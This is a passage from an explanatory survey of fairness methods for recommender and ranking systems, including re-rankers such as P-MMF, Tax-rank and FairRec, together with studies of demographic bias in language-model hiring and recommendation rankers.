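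Xu and colleagues tested FairDual on news and on Amazon books and electronics. With a recommender built on a language model, FairDual raised the ranking score of the worst-off fifth of news categories from 1.63% to 2.82% for lists of five, while the best competing method reached 2.25%. Accuracy also rose, from an NDCG of 0.0102 to 0.0115. The researchers attribute this to the fairness weights, which partly offset popularity bias. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to a well-trained system, because the initial accuracy was very low and they trained this recommender on only 1,024 examples to save computation.

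### Raising the worst-off provider as users arrive

A re-ranker can pursue the same aim without retraining. The method that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, describe maximises

average relevance per user + λ × the smallest value of eₚ/γₚ

Here λ sets the weight given to fairness, and a user's relevance is the sum of the scores in that user's list. eₚ is how often provider p's items have appeared, and γₚ is the most exposure p may receive. In the experiments, γₚ was proportional to the number of items p offers, so the worst-off provider is the one with the least exposure relative to the size of its catalogue. A provider could gain exposure by listing near-copies of its items.

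The platform has to fill each list before it knows who will arrive next, so P-MMF keeps a running score adjustment for each provider, which can be positive or negative. It adds the adjustment to the scores of that provider's items and shows the items with the highest totals. After each user, P-MMF compares the exposure each provider has just received with a target and raises the adjustment for those that fell short.

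Suppose providers A and B have one item each and three users each see one item. Each provider may appear up to three times, λ is 1, and a bonus rises by 0.1 for each missing exposure. (The full method also smooths these changes over time.)

| User | Relevance (A, B) | Bonus (A, B) | Total (A, B) | Shown | Exposure so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.60 | A | 1, 0 |
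| 2 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.2, 0.3 | 1.00, 1.05 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.30, 1.10 | A | 2, 1 |

The exposure targets for A and B both start at three. The first user sees A, which leaves A two exposures short and B three short, so their bonuses become 0.2 and 0.3. The second user likes the two items almost equally, so B's larger bonus puts it first. A now has only two places left, so both targets fall to two, because a higher target for B alone would not help the worst-off provider. B received one exposure in this round and A none, so A's bonus rises by 0.2 and B's by 0.1. Both bonuses are now 0.4, so the third user gets the more relevant item.

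Average relevance is 0.85, compared with 0.87 if everyone had seen A. The worst-off provider has a third of its maximum exposure instead of none, so the objective rises from 0.87 to 1.18. λ also limits the bonuses, which here cannot add up to more than 1.

In a simulation on 5% of the data from the review site Yelp, Xu and colleagues compared the max-min term with one based on the logarithm of each provider's exposure. At three settings of λ, the max-min term raised the exposure of the least-exposed 60% of providers by 13% to 19%, and the logarithmic term by 10% to 16%.

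They then tested P-MMF on four full datasets against seven other methods. Its objective score was 0.6% to 2% above the best competitor's in 11 of 12 comparisons and 11% above it in the other. These gains are weak evidence of fairness, because the fairness term cannot exceed one, while total scores for lists of 20 ranged from 12 to 18. At equal recommendation quality, P-MMF gave the worst-off provider more exposure than its strongest competitors did, which is better evidence. However, the "providers" in the Yelp data were cities, so that test does not show whether P-MMF is fair to individual businesses.

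P-MMF takes 17 to 40 milliseconds per user, which is fast enough for live use. It hardly slows down as the catalogue grows, because it needs one price per provider rather than one per item. In the experiments, it reset the prices after every 256 users. Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of accounting for items that stay relevant for a long time, such as games and clothes.

The prices can't help providers whose items the retrieval stage leaves out, so the system would first need separate retrieval quotas, as Wang and Joachims propose.

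### Taxation as a dial between accuracy and equality

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxation Perspective for Fair Re-ranking*, compare re-ranking to taxing items that get a lot of exposure and giving the proceeds to items that get little. They show that most earlier re-rankers, including P-MMF, amount to adding a tax or subsidy to each item's score. Such a subsidy can take effect abruptly. If every user's scores are 0.9 for one item and 0.6 for another, raising the weaker item's subsidy from 0.29 to 0.31 moves it from second to first for every user.

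Their own method, Tax-rank, maximises

Σᵢ γᵢ vᵢ^(1−t) / (1 − t)

where vᵢ is item i's utility, such as its expected number of clicks, γᵢ is the item's weight and t is the tax rate. At t = 1, the sum of γᵢ log vᵢ replaces this formula. For two items of equal weight, the objective allows the richer one to give up as many as (v_rich/v_poor)^t clicks for each click the poorer one gains. If one item has 40 clicks and the other 10, that is one click at t = 0, four at t = 1 and 16 at t = 2.

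Suppose 100 users each see one of two items, and 50% would click on item 1 and 20% on item 2.

| Tax rate | Places (item 1, item 2) | Expected clicks (item 1, item 2) | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0 | 50, 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 71, 29 | 35.7, 5.7 | 41.4 |
| 1 | 50, 50 | 25, 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 39, 61 | 19.4, 12.3 | 31.6 |
| Very high | 29, 71 | 14.3, 14.3 | 28.6 |

At a tax rate of zero, the platform ignores fairness, and at a very high rate it produces max-min fairness. In this market, a rate of 1 gives the items equal exposure. At higher rates, the item that fewer people want gets most of the places, because it needs more exposure to get as many clicks. The choice of utility matters as much as the rate. If the platform counts exposure instead of clicks, any positive tax rate splits the places equally.

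Tax-rank first decides how much exposure each item should get overall. It then calculates each user's probability of seeing each item and draws the lists at random. Small changes in the tax rate therefore cause small changes in the probabilities. Xu, Ye and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss of accuracy, but it is too loose to be of much practical use. With 10,000 users and a tax rate of 1, it guarantees a share of accuracy on the order of 1%.

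In tests on Yelp and on an advertising dataset, Tax-rank balanced clicks and equality better than FairRec (described next) and P-MMF. The tests measured equality between items with the Gini coefficient, which neither FairRec nor P-MMF is designed to reduce. The researchers suggest raising the tax when traffic is high and a few items dominate, and lowering it when traffic falls, but they didn't test this in a changing market.

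### Guarantees for both providers and users

P-MMF and Tax-rank do not control which users bear the cost. Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, guarantee a minimum exposure to providers and also limit how much worse off one user can be than another. They treat each item as a separate provider and assume that every place in a list attracts the same attention. FairRec works as follows:

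1. Multiply the number of users by the length of their lists, divide by the number of items and round down. This is the highest minimum exposure that all items could have. Make that many copies of each item.
2. Put the users in any order. Let each in turn take the most relevant item that still has a copy left and is not yet on that user's list. Continue until the copies run out or a user finds nothing to take.
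3. If some lists are still too short, remove the limit on copies and continue in turn, starting with the next user in the order.

In the small market described earlier, two women and two men choose among items A1 and A2 from one provider and B1 and B2 from another. If each user sees two items, there are eight places for four items, so each item gets two copies. The table shows which items each user takes, with the relevance to that user in brackets.

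| Round | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Man 1 | Man 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (0.9) | A2 (0.9) | A1 (0.9) | A2 (0.9) |
| 2 | B1 (0.7) | B2 (0.7) | B1 (0.3) | B2 (0.3) |

Every item appears twice. If all users received their two favourites, A's items would have appeared three times each and B's once each. The women lose nothing, while each man's total relevance falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

Patro and colleagues prove that every item appears at least once and that, with lists of length k, all but at most k items reach the full minimum. The guarantee for users is "envy-freeness up to one item", meaning that no user would prefer another user's list to their own if one item were removed from the other list.

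This guarantee is weak for short lists. If each user in this market sees only one item, each item has one copy. When the women choose first, average relevance is 0.9 for women and 0.3 for men. When the men choose first, it is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. Both results satisfy the guarantee, since removing the only item from a list leaves nothing to envy. FairRec protects individuals but does not prevent a gap between women and men.

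The researchers tested FairRec on 855 businesses near Manhattan and on the music site Last.fm. When a standard model recommended 20 items to each user, the less-exposed half of the providers got 5% of all exposure in the Manhattan data and 11% on Last.fm. FairRec gave nearly all providers the guaranteed minimum exposure while making recommendations only slightly worse for users. However, the Last.fm data contain 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists, so the highest minimum FairRec could guarantee was two listeners per artist.

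FairRec computes everyone's recommendations at once, which suits a weekly email better than a website where users arrive one by one. *TFROM* (2021) presents simpler rules that work in both settings. They balance exposure between providers with several items each and spread the loss of recommendation quality over individual users. On three datasets, they improved fairness for both providers and users, and quality fell only slightly.

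### What a minimum exposure costs

Greenwood and colleagues had shown that guaranteeing providers a minimum exposure need not make recommendations worse for users. If users far outnumber providers and have varied tastes, each provider is the favourite of enough people to reach that minimum. In *Equity by Design*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) asked whether this still holds when each user sees several items. They used MovieLens film ratings, Amazon reviews and a simulated market, and calculated the best possible recommendations for lists of one, five and ten items.

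When each user was recommended one item, even the highest possible minimum left users almost no worse off, but with ten items it lowered average relevance by 15% to 25%. Each extra place holds an item that the user likes less, so the losses add up over the list. The researchers expect larger losses when most users want the same few items.

The guarantee also becomes stricter as lists get longer, which may explain part of the contrast. The MovieLens data have 943 users and 1,680 films. If each user sees one film, some films can't appear, so the highest minimum exposure that can be guaranteed to every film is zero, which causes no loss. With ten films per user, the minimum is five. The Amazon and simulated data have as many users as items, so the highest minimum requires exactly equal exposure for every item. The 15% to 25% loss therefore comes from an extreme requirement, and a platform could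 choose a lower minimum.

Seputis and colleagues also studied groups of users, defined mostly by taste. When they maximised average relevance or protected the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups got 20% to 40% less relevance than advantaged ones. Focusing on the groups with the largest losses narrowed these differences without much harm to the rest. At the setting they used for their Amazon tests, this method is max-min fairness between 18 groups of users.

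In simulated sales, a moderate minimum often increased the share of stock sold, because the most popular items would otherwise sell out early. Sales value also rose, partly because the researchers had assumed that less popular items are worth more.

### Adapting a trained model

Some methods combine elements of training and re-ranking. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) leave the recommender unchanged and train a small network of about 2,100 parameters that adds a correction to each score. To change the definition of fairness, a platform retrains only this network.

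Li and colleagues train the model to preserve NDCG while bringing exposure closer to a target. Both measures depend on each item's position, which changes abruptly when two items swap places and so provides no useful gradient for training. They therefore replace the sorting step with a smooth approximation that gives each item a probability of holding each position.

Li and colleagues divide providers by past exposure into the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%. One part of their fairness loss compares the exposure of these three groups with a target, and another part compares providers within each group. Without the second part, a method can create what they call "pseudo-fairness". For example, CPFair, an earlier re-ranker, moved exposure from the top group to the other two, but most of it went to a few providers in each of those groups.

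In the tests, each group's target was a third of all exposure. The middle group had three times as many providers as either of the others, so a provider in the middle was meant to get a third as much exposure as one at the top or bottom. The method also allows targets proportional to group size, which a platform could use to avoid this.

### Comparing methods under one setup

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the data, base models and list lengths differ. *FairDiverse* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a toolkit of algorithms for fair and diverse search and recommendation. Li and colleagues used the toolkit and the original code to test eight earlier methods against their own. The table shows some of their results for 11,742 users and 196 brands of beauty products on Amazon, with 20 items per list.

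| Method | NDCG | Gini coefficient | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.100 | 0.726 | 2.07 |
| Multi-FR (penalty in training) | 0.091 | 0.664 | 2.19 |
| FairDual | 0.093 | 0.646 | 2.34 |
| FairRec | 0.085 | 0.686 | 2.10 |
| Tax-rank | 0.086 | 0.654 | 1.79 |
| CPFair | 0.093 | 0.643 | 1.56 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.094 | 0.628 | 2.25 |

Lower values of the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation mean more equal exposure. Every method in the table lowered the Gini coefficient. Tax-rank and CPFair also lowered the coefficient of variation, but the other four methods raised it.

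The measures can disagree because the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) reacts more strongly than the Gini coefficient to a few very large values. Suppose five of ten providers have 20% of the exposure each and the rest have none. The Gini coefficient is 0.5 and the coefficient of variation is 1. If one provider instead gets 46% and the other nine get 6% each, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.36 because every provider now has some exposure, but the coefficient of variation rises to 1.2 because one provider has far more than the rest. Li and colleagues used mainly the Gini coefficient to decide which version of each trained model to keep, which may partly explain why their method does best on that measure.

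Their method reduced NDCG by 6% on the beauty data and by 13% on a large collection of beer ratings, although they describe its loss of accuracy as negligible. Most of the other methods lost more. FairDual reduced accuracy in these tests, although it had improved accuracy in its developers' own tests. Neither FairDual nor FairRec finished within the time limit on the beer data, which cover 12,483 users and 48,971 beers.

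### Feedback after the correction

A one-time correction to exposure may not last, because the platform learns from the clicks that follow. Suppose a music site ranks two equally good artists by their total past clicks, 800 for one and 200 for the other. The site gives them equal exposure for one week, and each gains 50 clicks, bringing the totals to 850 and 250. The first artist therefore returns to the top as soon as the correction ends. A longer correction helps only if the site also changes how it estimates relevance, for example by adjusting clicks for position.

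P-MMF keeps correcting, but it treats the relevance scores as fixed. If the platform retrains its model on clicks from the re-ranked lists, the scores change. LTP-MMF, which Li and colleagues cite, extends P-MMF to handle this. Li and colleagues' own method groups providers by past exposure, so a provider it has successfully promoted still counts as underexposed until the platform regroups the providers. New providers have no past exposure to group them by. Li and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

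### Evidence from live platforms

Rampisela notes that most research on fairness in recommender systems relies on offline experiments, which use stored data. All the tests in this section are offline too. Stored data can show how a method would have distributed exposure, but not how users and providers would have reacted. These reactions matter because the argument for a minimum exposure is partly commercial. Patro and colleagues and the developers of P-MMF warn that providers who get too little exposure will leave the platform, leaving it with less to offer users, but none of their experiments tests this.

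The live tests at LinkedIn and Google described earlier used simpler methods and found no clear loss of activity. They did not show whether the people and firms that gained exposure earned more or stayed longer.

A platform can also protect providers without changing its recommendations. Patro and colleagues give the example of Airbnb, which offered new hosts a guaranteed minimum income to attract them.

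## Language models that rank or recommend

Most of the rankers described so far learn from records of clicks, ratings or past decisions. A language model can rank applicants or films from written descriptions alone. There are four common ways to use one:

- Scoring: the model receives one applicant's details and answers with a score or a yes or no. The system then sorts the applicants by their scores.
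- Comparing pairs: the model picks the better of two applicants, and the system ranks everyone by the number of wins.
- Writing a list: the model receives all the candidates, or only a user's history, and writes out names or titles in order.
- Embedding: a related kind of model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. The system ranks resumes by how close their numbers are to those of the job description.

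A language model generates each piece of its answer from all the text before it, so rewording the request or listing the same applicants in a different order can change the ranking. Suppose a model compares pairs of equally good applicants and picks the one listed first 60% of the time. If the prompt always lists the man before the woman, the model picks the man in 60% of comparisons, even if sex itself has no effect on its choices. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes this advantage.

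Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, measured how the wording of a request affects recommendations. They trained Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, to recommend ten films and then rephrased the request in several ways. The average overlap between lists (the number of films in both divided by the number in at least one) was 0.68, so about two of the ten films changed. Training on 37 different wordings raised the overlap to 0.75.

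### What a swap test measures

The usual fairness test for these systems is to change only a name, a pronoun or a stated group in the input and check whether the result changes. It comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers matching resumes with different names.

Passing this test does not guarantee group fairness. Suppose a model ranks three men and three women by years of uninterrupted work, and the women have fewer years because they took parental leave. Changing the names does not change the order, but the men take the first three places. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, as in the earlier list of six applicants.

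A model can also fail the test when the group averages are equal. Suppose a woman and a man with equal qualifications apply for a nursing job, and another such pair applies for an engineering job. The model ranks the woman first for nursing and the man first for engineering. Swapping the names of the two applicants for either job reverses their order, so the model fails the test. Women and men still have the same average exposure across the two jobs, 0.82.

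Researchers often call swap tests "counterfactual", but the formal definition of counterfactual fairness is stricter. The definition in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) keeps fixed only the part of a user's record that the sensitive attribute did not cause. A swap test keeps everything except that attribute fixed, including a career break that the person might not have taken if they had been the other sex.

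### Name swaps in hiring

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model received one applicant's profile at a time and answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview. For each model, the study compared 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. For 13 of the models, it also compared 48,048 pairs of women's and men's profiles.

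The oldest model was GPT-3.5-turbo. Its output was "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for white applicants than for Black applicants, and 1.92 points more often for men than for women. None of the later models significantly favoured white applicants or men. Most favoured Black applicants, including three of the newest, Gemma-4-31B (by 0.67 points), Qwen3.5-397B (1.04) and GLM-5.1 (1.60).

GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex, but its decisions still changed with the applicant's name. It accepted only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684. Changing the applicant's sex reversed the decision in 7% of pairs, although the acceptance rates for men and women differed by only 0.11 percentage points. Some of these reversals may be reactions to particular names rather than to sex, which comparing two women's names could reveal. Using many names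 for each group also helps separate the two effects. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight groups.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) examined four recent models and detected no significant differences for MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. For the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, 29 comparisons were significant. That model gave the same surgeon's resume a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. How much such a gap matters depends on how close the other applicants' scores are.

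According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested how language models responded to name changes in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but asking for a ranking instead of a rating had about as large an effect as changing the name.

### A staffing company's resume ranker

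*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, August 2026) tested an embedding model that ranks resumes by their similarity to a job description. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The test covered five jobs with 100 invented candidates each. Language models wrote a neutral resume for each candidate and nine versions that were meant to keep the qualifications but change the person's sex, age, home location, languages or disability.

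The researchers calculated nine measures for each of the ten versions. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Average similarity scores changed by at most 0.0074, but candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100. The version describing an older woman with a disability had the largest movement and was the only one to exceed the limit of five places. The other three results that needed investigation concerned ranking quality, and one of them was for the neutral resumes.

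These results are weak evidence of fairness because the researchers ranked each version's 100 candidates only against each other. If the model had lowered the score of every older woman with a disability by the same amount, their order would have stayed the same. The change in average score would show this penalty, but the rank-based measures would not.

The study's adaptation of the 80% rule has the same weakness. It measures how many of the original top ten stay there, and the lowest result was 84%. But every version puts ten of 100 candidates in the top ten, so the selection rates are equal by design.

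Every version also changed at least two characteristics, so the study does not isolate the effect of sex, age or disability alone. The rewriting itself may also have caused some of the change in results. Rewriting resumes without changing the group would measure that effect.

### Twin profiles in five languages

In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, avoided the first of these problems by changing one profile at a time while keeping its competitors the same. Their dataset, published in November 2026, contains 4,019 invented freelancers, 200 project descriptions and 200 short searches. It also includes a twin profile for 669 of the freelancers, which differs from the original only in pronouns, gendered job titles and other grammatical signs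 of sex.

They tested 11 embedding models with three measures:

- Overlap: among the cases where at least one twin reaches the top ten, the share where both do.
- Rank shift: the average number of places between the twins.
- Direction: whether the shifts tend to favour one sex, from −1 (always the masculine version) to 1 (always the feminine version).

To calculate direction, the researchers number the shifts from smallest to largest. They add the numbers assigned to shifts that favour the feminine version, subtract those assigned to shifts that favour the masculine one, and divide by the sum of all the numbers. Suppose shifts of one and two places favour the feminine version and a shift of six places favours the masculine one. The shifts are numbered 1, 2 and 3, so direction is (1 + 2 − 3)/6 = 0, although the masculine versions rank one place higher on average. A direction of zero therefore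 does not guarantee that the groups have equal average positions, let alone equal exposure.

The table shows some of the results for project descriptions.

| Model and language | Overlap | Rank shift | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base), French | 0.20 | 525 | −0.99 |
| Nomic Embed (v2), French | 0.42 | 198 | −0.82 |
| Arctic Embed (m), French | 0.62 | 162 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B), French | 0.83 | 106 | −0.22 |
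| Qwen3 (0.6B), English | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

With E5 (base) in French, in four out of five cases only one twin reached the top ten, and nearly all the shifts favoured the masculine version. Arctic Embed (m) also moved French profiles a long way, but about equally in both directions. In English, almost all of Qwen3's shifts favoured the feminine version, but the average shift was less than half a place. Most of the large shifts were far below the places a recruiter would look at, so overlap is the more practical measure.

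All the models were stable in English and Dutch but much less stable in French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives often have masculine and feminine forms. The English twins differ in only a few pronouns, so these results do not show how names would affect the rankings. Fairness did not require worse rankings, since Arctic Embed (v2, l) ranked candidates best for project descriptions and had a direction between −0.10 and 0.12 in the three gendered languages, though its average shifts were still over 100 places.

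### Does stating a user's sex or age change the recommendations?

In *CFaiRLLM*, Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and a model they call "GPT-4.0 mini" for recommendations based on ten films or songs from a user's history. They then repeated the request with the user's sex, age group or both added. The study covered 150 users for films and 150 for music. This table shows how much the film lists requested with the user's sex overlapped with those requested without it.

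| Films in the prompt | Overlap for men | Overlap for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated | 0.676 | 0.613 | 0.064 |
| Most recent | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.042 |
| Random | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.001 |

The study measures unfairness as the gap between the groups, so the random films look fairest even though those lists changed most. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) likewise criticizes the measure for ignoring how similar the lists are overall. The very low overlap may also mean that the two prompts contained different random films.

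Much of the change in the other two rows may have nothing to do with sex. Stating a user's sex left an overlap of 0.59 to 0.68, but rewording alone left 0.68 in the study by Goksu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the models differed.

Deldjoo and Di Noia's main contribution is a second measure, which counts only recommended films that the user is known to like. They report that this makes the gaps three to ten times smaller. But in their table, the gap between women and men grows from 0.001 to 0.021 for random films. For the highest-rated films it shrinks from 0.064 to 0.015, but only because so few recommendations match a known favourite, and the relative gap grows from 9% to 22%. The measure also misses equally good alternatives. If two lists each contain two films that the user likes, but have none of these in common, the overlap is zero.

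The widest gaps in the study were usually between groups defined by both sex and age, which Deldjoo and Di Noia attribute to stronger stereotypes. Chance could also explain this. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that comparisons across many groups need a correction for the number of groups. If 150 users are split into six equal groups instead of two, random variation alone makes the expected gap between the highest and lowest group averages almost four times as wide. With the highest-rated films, the observed gap only doubled, from 0.064 to 0.129.

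A more direct test is to compare the quality of the recommendations. Rampisela and colleagues did this in their study of four models from 2024, described earlier, and found that adding three sensitive attributes to the prompt usually made little difference to quality. For films, GLM-4-9B's NDCG fell from 0.231 to 0.215 and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.207 to 0.221. The exception was Ministral-8B, whose NDCG for music fell from 0.310 to 0.208.

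Lists can still change a great deal. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, gave six models with freely available weights the same user history and changed one statement about the user. They measured the change in the lists on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For films, the average change was 0.45 when the statement concerned sex, 0.63 for age and 0.71 for race. This study also did not compare these changes with those caused by simple rewording. The share of recommendations that matched the user's favourite genres differed by 0.03 to 0.31 between the two versions, but the study does not report which group did worse.

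Lu and colleagues also tried to suppress the signal of the user's sex inside the models. In Qwen3-32B, this reduced the internal difference between the two versions by a factor of almost eight, but the change in the film lists more than doubled, from 0.36 to 0.76.

Changing the training data is not a simple remedy either. When Goksu and colleagues trained their model on equal numbers of examples from women and men, the share of users whose list included a film they went on to like fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. The gap between women and men, measured without sex in the prompt, rose from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. With 1,375 women and 3,620 men, gaps of this size can easily arise by chance, so the experiment does not show that balancing made the model less fair.

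### Harm or personalization?

In hiring, changing a candidate's name should not affect the ranking, because a name is not a qualification. But in a recommender system, the user receives the list and may want the system to consider their age or sex. Goksu and colleagues therefore do not treat a changed list as proof of discrimination.

Deldjoo and Di Noia argue that the test should be whether the new list suits the user. In one of their examples, a fan of action films mentions that she is a woman and gets *Pride and Prejudice* and *Little Women*, which reflect a stereotype instead of her known taste. Suppose women would enjoy an average of six out of ten recommended films when the prompt doesn't mention sex. If stating it raises that number to seven, women benefit. If it lowers women's number to four while men's stays at six, the system has harmed women as a group.

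Job recommendations should do more than match people's tastes. In Burke's example, a site that learned from clicks could steer women towards lower-paid jobs. Age needs checking too. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* found that age affected job recommendations more than sex did, while sex had the larger effect on news recommendations.

Whether a model should use personal information also depends on who provides it. A 70-year-old who mentions their age when asking for an exercise class probably wants the model to use it, and getting the same list as without it would be a failure. The same person may object if a platform adds their age to every request without asking. Deleting all such statements would not solve the problem because, as Deldjoo and Di Noia point out, some users mention their identity to get better suggestions, and a person's history can reveal it anyway.
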